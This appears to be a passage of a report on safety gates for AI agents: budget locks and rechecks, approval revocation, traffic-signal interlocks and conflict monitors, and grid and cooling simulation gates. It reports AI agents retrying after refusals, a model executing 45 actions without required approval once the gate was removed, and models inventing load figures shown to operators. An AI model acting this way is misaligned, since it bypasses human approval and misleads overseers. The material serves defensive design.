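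The hand-written transaction was as safe as MasuGate. MasuGate's advantage is that it keeps the rules separate from the code that moves the money. Five sample rule changes, such as a new limit for each agent, required changing 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version, compared with four in MasuGate, plus 18 lines in its policy files. Line counts are a crude measure of effort, but fewer changes to trusted code leave fewer chances to break the spending step.

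In the second test, which used up to 64 teams, 10% of transfers waited one second for approval while other requests competed for the same budgets. The table shows how many waiting approvals became unusable and how much unrelated work finished within that second.

| Remedy | Approvals lost | Unrelated work, 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock kept during review | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
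| Global lock released, then recheck | 100% | 100% | 89.5% | 13.9% |
| MasuGate recheck, one lock per budget | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate hold | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate reservation | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

Rechecking lost every approval because the test was designed so that competitors would use up the money first. Where budgets usually have room to spare, it would lose far fewer approvals and may be the better choice because it doesn't tie up any money.

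With 64 teams, even the best remedy finished less than a fifth of the unrelated work in time. Peng and Wu attribute the lower figures for holds and reservations to database overhead and queues in the prototype. A real review takes minutes or hours, so most unrelated work would probably finish while the manager was deciding. Reservations did better than holds because a refused request leaves the queue at once. In a smaller version of the test, a competing request waited about a second under a hold, but the reservation system refused it before the manager decided.

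A third test measured speed, using 512 transfers across 16 budgets and no approvals. When the protected step contained no slow work, MasuGate's recheck version handled 88.9 transfers a second, 13% fewer than the global lock. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, the global lock fell to 52.7 a second, while the recheck version handled 86.4. The global lock had been spending just under 10 milliseconds on each transfer and processed them all in a single queue, so the extra 10 roughly halved its speed. MasuGate could work on other budgets during the delay. Its reservation version was slower, at about 64 a second, because it kept records that only a waiting approval would need.

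That advantage depends on how evenly agents spread their spending. With 16 budgets, two random transfers share a budget only one time in 16. If nearly all agents drew on a single departmental budget, MasuGate would have to queue them much as the global lock does.

### A purchase with several limits

The last test is closest to real procurement. In each run, 256 scripted purchases had to pass checks on the agent's running costs, the team's budget, the stock and any approval required. About a fifth needed approval. Half of the demand went to busy teams and items, and the busiest team had already spent 9,000 of its 10,000 units, leaving enough for one more order. A purchase counted as valid if the facts that justified it still held when it went through.

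| System | Purchases completed | Valid purchases | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 82% |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 62% |
| MasuGate, recheck | 70.6 | 70.6 | 100% |
| MasuGate, reservation | 70.6 | 70.6 | 100% |

Microsoft's toolkit checks and charges an agent's running costs in one step, and no agent exceeded that limit in any run. That protection did not extend to team budgets and stock, which the toolkit checked in separate steps before the purchase, and every run ended with one team and one stock item over their limits. Heng had a similar problem in an early experiment, where the limiter counted entries in an internal record instead of the commands that the test scored, and teams ran 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20.

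Omnigent, another system for governing agents, completed the most purchases but also had the most stale approvals. On average, 19.2 of its 20.8 approvals were based on facts that no longer held. MasuGate's reservation and recheck versions had no stale approvals, but the reservation version averaged 13.8 approvals and the recheck version only 4.4.

Peng and Wu designed MasuGate and also set up both competing products, keeping the budget check separate from the purchase in each. A developer could connect either competitor more closely to the database's own locks, so the results compare ways of connecting a check more than the products at their best. The scripts also fixed the number of conflicts, which isolates the cause well but cannot show how often real agents would collide or how they would respond to a refusal. A refused agent might split the order, for example.

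### What should a recheck compare?

A recheck can be too strict, for example if it requires an office's whole budget to be unchanged. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this problem for 16 infrastructure actions, such as restarting a job or giving someone a new role. They made 1,600 harmless changes just before the action ran. A check that refused after any change in the system blocked 100% of the actions. One that refused when the record's version number had changed blocked 80%. A check that tested the actual safety conditions blocked none, and it let no harmful action through on the conditions it covered.

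The third check works like the one suggested for the tablets, which tests only whether the balance still covers the order. But when Zheng and colleagues tested it against five dangers not on its list of conditions, it missed all five. One was an exhausted quota stored in a different table from the record the agent was about to change. The two stricter checks also missed this one, because the record itself had not changed.

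Adding the second table to the check is only a partial fix. In a related test, an agent deleted a file while another process was adding a reference to it. The extended check still allowed the deletion whenever the two operations overlapped. The check worked only when both processes had to take the same lock first. For a budget, every program that changes the balance therefore has to use the lock, including programs unrelated to agents.

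The gate also has to keep its own record of what the agent read. When the researchers relied on a version number supplied by the agent, harmful actions got through in 4.9% of decisions. Some models wrote down the wrong number, which happened to match the new version.

The wording of a refusal affects whether an agent retries. When Zheng and colleagues told models only that the version had changed, the models retried in 48.2% of cases, although no retry was safe. When they told the models which condition had failed and what the current value was, this fell to 1.6%. A refusal such as "the team has spent 10 of its 10 credits" is more useful than "conflict", although stronger models may need less help than the small open models tested.

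### When someone withdraws the approval

Sometimes an agent loses its permission to spend while the money is still available. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests this with a system called CommitGate, which Peng and Wu cite as CommitGuard. In one set of tests, one service stored the approval and another stored the record the agent wanted to change.

A version check on the record let the action through after someone had withdrawn the approval, because the record had not changed. Asking the approval service again just before the action caught earlier withdrawals but missed any that came between the answer and the action. The reliable method used a single-use permit, which the approval service issued for the exact action and the second service used up in the same step as the change. Each case gave the same result in all 15 runs.

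Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. In 23 runs, something relevant changed after the agent had requested approval. LangChain's standard approval feature still carried out all 28 affected changes, while the version with CommitGate refused all 28. The model had no turn between the change and the action, so no model, however careful, could have stopped it. In separate timing tests, CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

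A permit of this kind remains usable until it expires, even if the manager changes their mind, unless the system can revoke it. Reservations can have the same weakness. A short expiry reduces this risk but can block legitimate work. In one test with a busy client, almost no requests finished within a 100-millisecond limit. An organisation should therefore measure how long its requests take before it sets the expiry.

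### Spending outside the gate

MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every purchase and every change to the balance goes through it. If an administrator edits the database directly, or an employee pays with a card that the system does not track, the check will use the wrong balance. The guarantee also depends on the provider's code. If that code does not declare that a transfer uses the team's budget, MasuGate will not protect the budget.

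Outside suppliers are harder to include because their websites cannot take part in the agency's database transaction. The connection may drop after an agent sends an order but before the supplier replies. If the gate then releases the reserved money but the supplier accepted the order, the team may overspend. If the gate counts the money as spent but the order failed, another project may be refused money that is still available.

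Peng and Wu outline a solution but have not built it. Before sending an order, the gate would reserve the money and record the order under a unique identifier. It would hold the reservation until the outcome was known, then spend or release it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar system for computing resources, which reserves the maximum an operation could use and charges that maximum if the outcome stays unclear and no better measurement is available. Charging the maximum protects the budget, but it can charge a team for work that never happened.

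Two other systems delay outside actions. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets agents take reversible steps immediately but holds emails and money transfers until earlier conflicting work has finished. In a test of irreversible messages, it blocked all 500 invalid ones and released all 500 valid ones. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds outside actions until software has examined the whole task. In a test, it stopped all 45 risky workflows, while controls modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

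Neither result comes from a test of a shared budget. Holding an order until the end of a task also gives other agents more time to spend the budget, so the gate would have to reserve the money when the agent first requests the purchase or recheck the balance when the order goes out.

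## Safety interlocks on traffic signals

If the signals at each junction change every 30 seconds, a city with 150 AI-controlled junctions makes 18,000 changes an hour, far too many for people to approve. Engineers instead rely on interlocks, which block dangerous signal combinations regardless of the command or who sent it.

Railways have used interlocks since the nineteenth century. In a mechanical signal box, a signaller pulled levers that moved the signals and the track switches, which send a train onto one line or another. Pulling a lever slid steel bars that blocked any other lever whose movement would conflict with it. The signaller could not signal a train to proceed until every switch on its route was in the right position.

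The switches then stayed locked until the train had passed. If the signaller withdrew the signal, the switches stayed locked until an approaching train had time to stop. The facts that justified the signal could not change while a driver was relying on it, so the approval remained valid. A hold on a budget works in much the same way.

The interlock at a road junction covers only the lights. There are no track switches to lock, and a driver can ignore a red light. The interlock gives vehicles time to clear the junction with a yellow light, often followed by a short period when every signal is red.

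### From the AI's proposal to the lights

Where AI chooses the timings, the first layer is the optimiser, software that estimates how much traffic is coming and proposes which movements should get a green light and for how long. A movement is traffic that enters from one road and goes in a particular direction.

The controller receives the proposal and switches the lights. It blocks forbidden combinations and enforces the minimum green, yellow and all-red times. According to the *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, a controller that responds to traffic can vary the green between a minimum and a maximum, but the yellow and all-red times are fixed. The Delaware Administrative Code also prohibits varying the yellow from one cycle to the next within a timing plan. An optimiser can therefore adjust the green, but not the yellow and all-red times, which protect drivers when one stream stops and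 another starts.

The third layer is the conflict monitor, also called a malfunction management unit. *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from MARC, a regional agency in the Kansas City area, describes it as additional hardware that overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition.

The optimiser and the controller both act before the lights change, so either can prevent an unsafe combination of signals from appearing. The monitor acts just after the lights change, when drivers may already have seen the wrong signal.

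### Testing two commands at one junction

Suppose a side street joins a main street from the west. Leaving out pedestrians, the junction has four movements: northbound traffic going straight, southbound traffic, northbound traffic turning left on a green arrow, and traffic leaving the side street. The table shows which movements can have a green light at the same time.

| | Northbound | Southbound | Left turn | Side street |
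|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Southbound | Yes | – | No | No |
| Left turn | Yes | No | – | No |
| Side street | No | No | No | – |

The four movements form six pairs, and only two are compatible. The left turn conflicts with southbound traffic because it crosses the southbound lanes. The side street conflicts with the other three movements because a driver turning left out of it crosses or joins each of them. Movements can have a green light at the same time only if every pair among them is marked "yes" in the table.

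The table also depends on the type of signal. At many junctions drivers may turn left on an ordinary green after giving way to oncoming traffic. A green arrow is meant to give them a clear path, so Caltrans' *Steady (Stop-And-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of California's official manual, requires a red light for oncoming traffic going straight.

Suppose northbound and southbound traffic have had a green light for 22 seconds and the minimum is 15. The AI then requests a green light for northbound traffic and the left turn. The controller accepts the command because the two movements are compatible and the minimum has passed. It keeps the northbound light green, turns the southbound light yellow for four seconds and then red, waits two more seconds, and lights the left-turn arrow. If the command had arrived after nine seconds, the controller would have kept both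 existing lights green for six more.

If the AI requests green lights for southbound traffic and the conflicting left turn at the same time, the controller rejects the command because its table prohibits that pair, and the lights stay as they are. The controller does this even if the change would have reduced delays, and whether the command came from an AI error or an attacker.

The controller must check the change as well as the final combination. If it lit the left arrow while southbound traffic still had a yellow light, a southbound driver entering on yellow could hit a turning car, even though the lights would reach a legal combination a few seconds later. Caltrans therefore generally forbids a green arrow while conflicting traffic has a green or yellow light.

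### How quickly the monitor reacts

A failed controller could show a green light to southbound traffic and the left turn at the same time. NEMA's *Traffic Control Systems* (1989), a standard from the US trade association for electrical manufacturers, requires the monitor to trigger if conflicting signals last 450 milliseconds or more, and not to trigger if they last less than 200 milliseconds. Between those limits, either result is acceptable. The lower limit presumably keeps a momentary electrical overlap from shutting down a junction.

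In 450 milliseconds, a driver waiting at the line would barely have time to react to a wrong green, but a car approaching at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about six metres. The monitor therefore shortens the danger but does not remove it, so the controller's refusal is the more valuable protection.

The monitor measures the voltage on the wires running from the cabinet to the lamps. Like the receipts in UT Austin's lecture, it relies on what happened, not on what the controller was supposed to do. It also triggers when a movement has no light for a full second. The *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual* from EDI, which makes these monitors, describes another check for a yellow light shorter than 2.7 seconds. Because the monitor does not measure light, it could miss a burned-out red lamp whose wire still carries the right voltage.

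A database gate can fail closed by doing nothing, but traffic signals have to show drivers something. When the monitor finds a conflict, it switches the junction to flashing lights. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* recommends flashing red in every direction, which is slow but reasonably safe because everyone has to stop before entering.

Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires a separate flasher that keeps working with both the controller and the monitor removed. A scheduled change to flashing red must show yellow first, but the monitor can start the flashing at any moment, so a driver may see green turn straight to flashing red. Once a conflict triggers the monitor, it stays triggered until someone resets it, even after a power cut.

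### Mistakes in the monitor's own table

The monitor needs its own copy of the compatibility table. In NEMA's design, someone solders a small wire onto a circuit board for each compatible pair, and any pair without a wire counts as a conflict. NEMA's example for a standard junction with eight vehicle signals has 28 possible pairs, and only eight get a wire. If someone forgets a wire, the junction will flash unnecessarily. An extra wire is much more dangerous because the monitor will not detect a real conflict between that pair.

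An AI system that can change only software cannot change soldered wiring. But NEMA no longer recommends this standard for new designs, and a newer one connects the controller and the monitor more closely. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, describes a high-speed data link over which the two devices regularly check each other. The link can reveal a disagreement that neither device would find alone, but it should not let the controller, or an AI system connected to it, rewrite the monitor's table.

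Separate hardware also does not protect against a mistake that both devices share. At the example junction, an engineer might mark the left turn and southbound traffic as compatible in the conflict table because drivers used to turn there after giving way. If both devices use that table, the controller will accept the dangerous command and the monitor will not react.

Routine testing may not find this error. Under WSDOT's *Test Method T 423* (2024), technicians in Washington State replace the junction's programming card with a laboratory card, simulate conflicts and then put the original card back. A pass shows that the monitor works, but not that the original card is correct. A technician could check the original card by simulating each of the four forbidden pairs with it in place.

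### Limits on signal systems that learn

Many researchers now train optimisers by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for the results. The software could learn to take dangerous actions that improve its score, so researchers restrict which actions it can choose.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the order of the greens is fixed, and the AI decides only how long the current one lasts, between 15 seconds and a set maximum. Because the AI doesn't choose which signals are green together, it cannot request a forbidden combination.

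*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) lets the AI choose the next signals from eight compatible pairs, the same number as in NEMA's example. The AI cannot choose a forbidden pair because none is among its options, much as a locked railway lever prevents an operator from setting a conflicting route. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) likewise offers eight non-conflicting combinations at each of nine junctions, with a fixed five-second clearance between them.

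A compatible pair can still be wrong at a particular moment, for example before the current green has reached its minimum. *Evaluating the Robustness* deals with this by action masking. The model gives each action i a score zᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose the software can either switch to the side street, which has a score of 2, or keep the current green, which has a score of 1. The chance of switching is about 73%. If the minimum green time has not passed, the software replaces the 2 with a large negative number, such as −1,000,000, which makes the chance effectively zero. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used a simulation of a real road, also masked every change during the yellow and all-red periods.

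*Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) proposes dividing the work in a way that is closer to a real street. The mask follows a simple rule, where τ is the time the current green has lasted:

allowed choices = the current green only, if τ is below the minimum; otherwise any green

When the AI chooses a different green, the environment inserts the yellow light. The AI has no action that skips the yellow, so it cannot learn to skip it.

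The limits can also change with circumstances. In *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025), a separate module that coordinates several junctions sets which signals are available, and the learned part selects from them. *A Parallel Hybrid Action Space Reinforcement Learning Model* (2025) makes the limits adjustable, so a city could start close to its existing rules and give the AI more freedom in stages.

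A mask should not replace the controller's own checks. It often runs in the same program as the AI, so a single bug or intruder could disable both. It also depends on the program's record of how long the light has been green, which may be wrong if a message arrives late. Simulated lights always change as the code directs, so success in a simulator doesn't show how the mask would perform with a faulty controller or a wrongly wired junction.

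### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has controlled real traffic signals in Pittsburgh since 2012. In *SURTRAC*, Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) describe a computer at each junction that groups approaching vehicles into clusters and looks for the order of green lights that causes the least total delay. The computer can update this plan once a second, and it sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way.

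Surtrac controls the order and length of the greens, but the ordinary controller still enforces the minimum and maximum times, the transitions between signals and other safety constraints. In a pilot at nine junctions, researchers drove through the area at four times of day before and after installation, and found overall improvements of 20% to 40% in measures such as travel time, waiting time and emissions.

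The developers ran this test themselves. It measured traffic flow but not crashes, so it is evidence for the optimiser rather than the interlock. It suggests that an AI system can be useful without any control over the safety limits. The city later expanded the system. Carnegie Mellon University reported 50 junctions in 2019, 15% of the city's total, and Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) described a plan for nearly 150.

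When Surtrac started up in the pilot, it changed some of the controller's limits by writing a new configuration with longer maximum greens and quicker transitions after a gap in traffic. City staff can also adjust the minimum and maximum times through a web page, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers need to be able to make such changes, but anyone who can log in to the page can also loosen the limits on the AI. If a city gave an agent access to the page, the agent could adjust greens within the limits without approval, but a traffic engineer should approve any change to the limits.

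### Legal timings that still cause trouble

An interlock checks which lights are on together and for how long. It has no information about who is waiting or where the traffic will go next. For example, if the optimiser kept the main street green for ten minutes, every combination of lights would be legal while drivers in the side street waited.

A maximum green should prevent this, but the limit may depend on the optimiser. NEMA defines the maximum as the longest green after a detector registers opposing traffic, so the timer starts only when the controller receives a request from the other street. In the Surtrac pilot, the controller accepted these requests only from the optimiser, Surtrac, not directly from the detectors. If Surtrac had missed a car in the side street, the timer might never have started.

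The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes a setting called recall that can solve this problem. Each time the controller serves a conflicting movement, it automatically places a request for the side street. Drivers there then get a turn even if the optimiser skips them, although main-street traffic will sometimes stop when the side street is empty.

Ambulances need preemption, a special mode that replaces the optimiser's plan, but the compatibility table still has to apply. If an ambulance approaches from the south while the side street has a green light, the example junction needs four seconds of yellow and two of all-red before it can let the ambulance through. At 15 metres a second, the ambulance travels 90 metres in that time, so the request has to arrive while the ambulance is at least 90 metres away, and earlier still if other cars are queuing in front of it. When preemption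 begins, Caltrans allows a yellow light to return to green without turning red first, which helps if the ambulance is on the road that was about to stop.

A green light can also send more cars forward than the next stretch of road can hold. The queue then blocks the junction behind it, which engineers call spillback. A rough limit on the green is

g ≤ h × (K − q)

where g is the length of the green in seconds, h is the number of seconds between departing cars, K is the number of cars the next stretch can hold and q is the number already there. Suppose it holds 20 cars and 15 are queuing, and a car leaves every two seconds. If the queue ahead does not move, only 10 seconds of green will fit.

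The safety rule would then cause the jam, because a minimum green of 15 seconds would prevent the controller from ending the green in time. The check therefore has to run before the green starts. Smith and colleagues built a similar safeguard into Surtrac, which predicts spillback and changes the lights earlier to avoid it. Engineers can also test new timings in a traffic simulation before using them on the street.

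These checks mostly rely on forecasts and sensor data, so they are less certain than the compatibility table. A mistake in them usually causes delays, but a patient can die if an ambulance is delayed. If a forecast is missing or clearly wrong, the controller can go back to a fixed timing plan.

### International guidance on AI and physical equipment

Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, includes automated traffic flow among the uses that can harm people or property.

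Several of the guidance's recommendations support keeping safety functions independent of AI, although this is not one of its four principles. It warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. It also advises operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for switching back to systems without AI.

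At a junction, the controller and the monitor should keep working when the optimiser fails. The signals could then follow a fixed plan instead of flashing, since a failed optimiser does not make normal signals dangerous. The city would have to keep that plan up to date, because one written before the AI was installed may no longer suit the traffic.

CISA and its partners also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Taken strictly, this advice would discourage a system like Surtrac, which can revise its plan every second. As a practical compromise, engineers could approve the limits in advance and the interlock could enforce them on every change.

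Because the guidance is voluntary, a city that wants this separation has to require it when it buys the system, for example by specifying that the optimiser must have no credentials that can alter the controller's limits or the monitor's table. CISA and its partners also advise buyers to specify when AI features can be switched off and to keep control over switching them off.

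## Simulating a power-grid or cooling action before carrying it out

Grid operators calculate what an action would do under current conditions before they carry it out, because the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on how much electricity people are using. Opening a switch may have no noticeable effect at 3 a.m. but overload a line at 6 p.m. A traffic controller can use a fixed table of safe combinations instead, because a junction has only a few signals.

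An automatic check of this kind has four steps:

1. Software collects the latest measurements and uses them to estimate the state of the whole grid, since sensors are imprecise and don't cover every point.
2. It applies the proposed action to a digital twin of the grid and calculates how the power would flow.
3. It compares the predicted state with the limits on lines, voltages and generators.
4. It allows the action, reduces it to a safe size or blocks it.

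Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, expresses the decision as:

G(x, a) = 1 if a is a valid command and f̂(x, a) ∈ S; otherwise 0

Here, x is the current state of the grid, a is the action, f̂ is the model's prediction, and S is the set of safe states. The gate releases the command only if G is 1. Otherwise, it sends a person the list of limits that the command would break.

### The N-1 rule

A grid also has to stay within its limits if any single component, such as a line or a generator, fails just after the action. This is called the N-1 rule, where N is the total number of components.

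Suppose two parallel lines supply a town. Each can carry 100 MW, and they share a load of 90 MW equally. An agent proposes to supply a neighbouring district through the same lines, which would raise their combined load to 120 MW.

| | Load of 90 MW | Load of 120 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines working | 45 MW on each | 60 MW on each |
| Either line lost | 90 MW on the other | 120 MW on the other, 20 MW too much |

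With both lines working, the new flows are well within the limits. But if either line failed, the other would have to carry 120 MW, which is more than its 100 MW limit, so the gate blocks the action. It could also suggest moving only 10 MW of the district's demand, which would bring the load to 100 MW.

In general, the gate requires

|f(k, j)| ≤ F(k)

for every possible loss j and every remaining line k, where f(k, j) is the flow on line k after loss j and F(k) is that line's limit.

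Under the EU's legal definitions, published on EUR-Lex, the grid's state also depends on what the operator could do after a failure. If a battery in the town could supply 20 MW, and the remaining line could safely carry 120 MW until the battery did so, the grid would still be in its "normal state". Without a remedy like this, the action would put the grid in an "alert state", where nothing is overloaded yet but a single failure could cause an overload.

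*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires transmission operators, which run the high-voltage grid, to simulate the listed failures at least every 15 minutes. North American standards require a reliability assessment every 30 minutes, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Each action still needs its own check, because a run at 10:00 tests the grid as it is at that time. If an agent wants to move a district at 10:10, the gate has to repeat the analysis with the move included.

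On a grid with 2,000 components, checking one action takes 2,001 calculations, one for the intact grid and one for the loss of each component. Checking the loss of every pair of components would take almost two million more. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests how well AI agents find dangerous pairs when they can run the simulator only a limited number of times. It also checks whether agents stop too early and whether they have evidence for their findings. Its test network has 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. If an agent has checked 50 pairs and found no dangerous ones, a gate should treat the remaining pairs as unknown rather than safe.

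### Experiments with AI agents

Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Most published tests of grid agents use standard test networks instead of real grids.

In Zhang, Saber and colleagues' *Grid-Agent* (2025), one agent plans how to bring a power grid back within its limits, for example by changing switches, using batteries or cutting some customers' demand. Software applies the plan to a copy of the network and calculates the power flows. A second agent checks whether the plan fixed the problems without causing new ones. If the plan didn't improve the grid, the software undoes the changes to the copy and the first agent tries again.

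The researchers tested six language models on networks with up to 69 buses and 29 simultaneous violations. Four solved every scenario, while the two smallest solved 63% and 44%. Newer models would probably do better. These rates measure how often the agents found a repair, not how many dangerous actions the check would catch.

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, tested an agent on 39 cases in which the loss of a component caused limit violations. The agent fully repaired 17 cases and cut the total number of violations from 497 to 237. Results were worse on larger networks. A gate that requires every limit to hold should refuse a plan that leaves any violations, even if the plan removes half of them.

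Sometimes the power-flow calculation finds no solution. The gate should then block the action, since it has no prediction to compare with the limits. *RestoreBench* (2026) gave seven language models 46 cases where the calculation failed on a 118-bus network and asked them to make corrections until it worked. Models that could work as agents generally did better that way than as simple chatbots.

Rafy tested the simulation gate on a 14-bus network. In 500 trials, a script that stood in for a misled language model proposed 421 unsafe actions. A check of the command's format released all of them, and a filter for suspicious text released 210. The simulation gate released none and blocked no safe actions. But Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe and to block them, so the perfect score shows only that the software applied its rules correctly.

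Neither Grid-Agent nor TwinGridShield includes an N-1 check. Both could accept the 120 MW load in the example, since each line would carry only 60 MW at first.

A simulation can also inform a human approver. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, connected language models to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The models could run studies without approval, but an operator had to approve any action with effects outside the study, such as changing the system or sending an alert. In 1,416 runs with four models, no such action ran without approval. When the researchers removed the approval gate, one of the models carried out all 45 actions that should have waited for approval.

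The gate also takes every number shown to the operator directly from the simulator's results. Without it, only 39.2% of the model's answers had numbers that the results supported. An operator who relied on the other answers could have approved a switching action based on a line load that the model had made up.

Some grid actions must happen too quickly for a human to approve them. When a grid suddenly loses generation, its frequency falls within seconds, and generators have to respond. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) uses an AI model to propose adjustments to 48 simulated generators and checks each proposal in two stages.

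The first stage takes about two milliseconds and estimates the flow on each line:

new flow ≈ measured flow + H × change in generation

H is the share of the change that travels along the line. If a line carries 500 MW and takes 30% of a 200 MW increase, the estimate is 560 MW. This stage also caps generator changes at 300 MW per tenth of a second. The second stage predicts the grid's frequency over the next second and rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall too low or change too quickly. A conventional controller takes over after a rejection.

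Blocking an action can leave a grid unsafe. For example, doing nothing before a line is taken out of service for maintenance could overload neighbouring lines. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) receives a one-hour forecast and a countdown to each planned outage, and compares its possible actions in a forward simulation. An approval gate should likewise simulate doing nothing before it refuses an action on safety grounds.

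### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's cooling system is an early example of AI moving from recommendations to direct control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI company DeepMind developed in 2016 to recommend cooling settings. Data-centre managers decided whether to use each recommendation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the system cut cooling energy use by around 40%.

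By August 2018, the AI directly controlled the cooling at several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, Cooling Post reported. It chose the actions that would use the least energy while satisfying safety constraints. The local control system then checked the actions again before carrying them out.

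The second check is useful because the AI ran in the cloud, away from the equipment. Suppose the AI commands a water temperature of 28°C because a faulty sensor shows the servers as cooler than they are. A local limit of 24°C would block the command even though the AI predicted no problem. The second check adds little if both checks use the same incorrect limits.

These accounts are from 2018 and may not describe what Google uses today. DeepMind later tested a similar controller with the equipment maker Trane in two commercial buildings, where it cut energy use by about 9% in one and 13% in the other.

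Newer proposals give the simulation a wider role. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a data-centre design in which software decides where to run computing jobs. A digital twin must test each plan's effects on power, temperature and network delay before anything changes. If a plan fails, the software rules it out and looks for another. The twin also models effects that the planning software leaves out, such as short power surges.

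### City twins for water and flood control

Many cities use "digital twin" to mean a planning model. Engineers might simulate a once-in-a-century storm to decide where to build a storage tank, and they have months to question the result. A twin used as an approval gate must approve or block a change in pump speed within minutes, based on current water levels.

City digital twins that clearly have the power to block a command are hard to find. *Implementing a digital twin for optimized real-time control* (Lumley, Jursic Wanninger and colleagues, 2024) describes a twin for the sewage system of Gothenburg and its neighbouring towns in Sweden. Its role in real-time control goes beyond planning, but it would be a gate only if the pumps could not carry out a command that the twin had rejected.

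Suppose an agent wants to slow a pump during a storm to save energy. The storage basin has room for another 4,000 cubic metres. The forecast inflow is 3 cubic metres a second, and the slower pump would remove 2, so the basin would fill in

4,000 ÷ (3 − 2) = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

If forecasters expect the rain to last 60 minutes, the twin would allow the change. But if the inflow is 20% higher than forecast, at 3.6 cubic metres a second, the basin will fill in about 42 minutes (2,500 seconds) and then overflow. The small forecast error has a large effect because the basin stores only the difference between inflow and outflow.

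In *Stormwater digital twin with online quality control detects urban flood hazards*, Kim, Oh and Bartos list inaccurate rain forecasts, unreliable sensors and imperfect models as obstacles to stormwater digital twins. Their twin detects flood hazards, so it can warn people, but it does not decide whether a command runs.

### How a simulation can mislead

A twin can have the wrong figures for the equipment. Suppose the records list a limit of 100 MW for each line in the earlier example, but worn parts have reduced the actual limit to 85 MW. The gate would approve a rise in load from 80 to 95 MW, and the loss of either line would then overload the other.

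Rafy measured how often the gate releases unsafe actions when its model or measurements are wrong. It released 10% of them when the true limits were 5% below those in the model, and 30% when they were 20% below. With random errors of up to 20% in the measured loads, it released only 5.6%, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out.

Errors in network records can be just as harmful. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a 123-bus local grid with 26 solar power systems. Solar output raises the local voltage, so the operator sometimes limits that output. Groups of solar units requested to send more power, and a digital twin predicted whether the voltage would stay within its limits. Such grids carry power on three separate circuits called phases. When the records listed a solar unit on the wrong phase, the twin added the voltage rise to the wrong circuit and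 approved 42% of unsafe requests.

Making the check mandatory does not fix an error inside it. Xia gave two Claude models an improved version of the check. When the records contained the wrong phase, 19 of 100 unsafe requests led to a violation if the check was optional and 24 if it was mandatory, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all of the harmful approvals had passed the check.

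Outdated readings can make a good model's prediction wrong. Suppose the twin's last reading shows 85 MW across the two lines, and an action would add 10 MW. The predicted total of 95 MW passes the N-1 check. But if the load has since risen to 95 MW, the action will bring it to 105 MW, more than one line can carry alone. Repeating the check just before the action runs, as with a shared budget, helps only if the readings are new, so the gate should reject readings older than a set age.

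A simulation may also miss failures that its model does not represent. Rafy's model covers power flows but not voltage limits, cascading failures or a series of harmful actions. Shamseldein's second stage treats the whole grid as a single large generator, so it cannot detect oscillations in which generators in one region swing against those in another.

Such failures can bring down a whole grid. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel found a combination of causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel also cited the system's inability to control excessive voltage. A check of line loads alone would not have covered these causes.

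The N-1 rule is similarly limited because it assumes that components fail one at a time. During the blackout, high voltage caused protective equipment to disconnect many renewable power plants, according to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. EPRI also notes that a generator became unavailable the night before and operators had not replaced it by the next day. It concludes that simulation depends on accurate models and timely reassessment.

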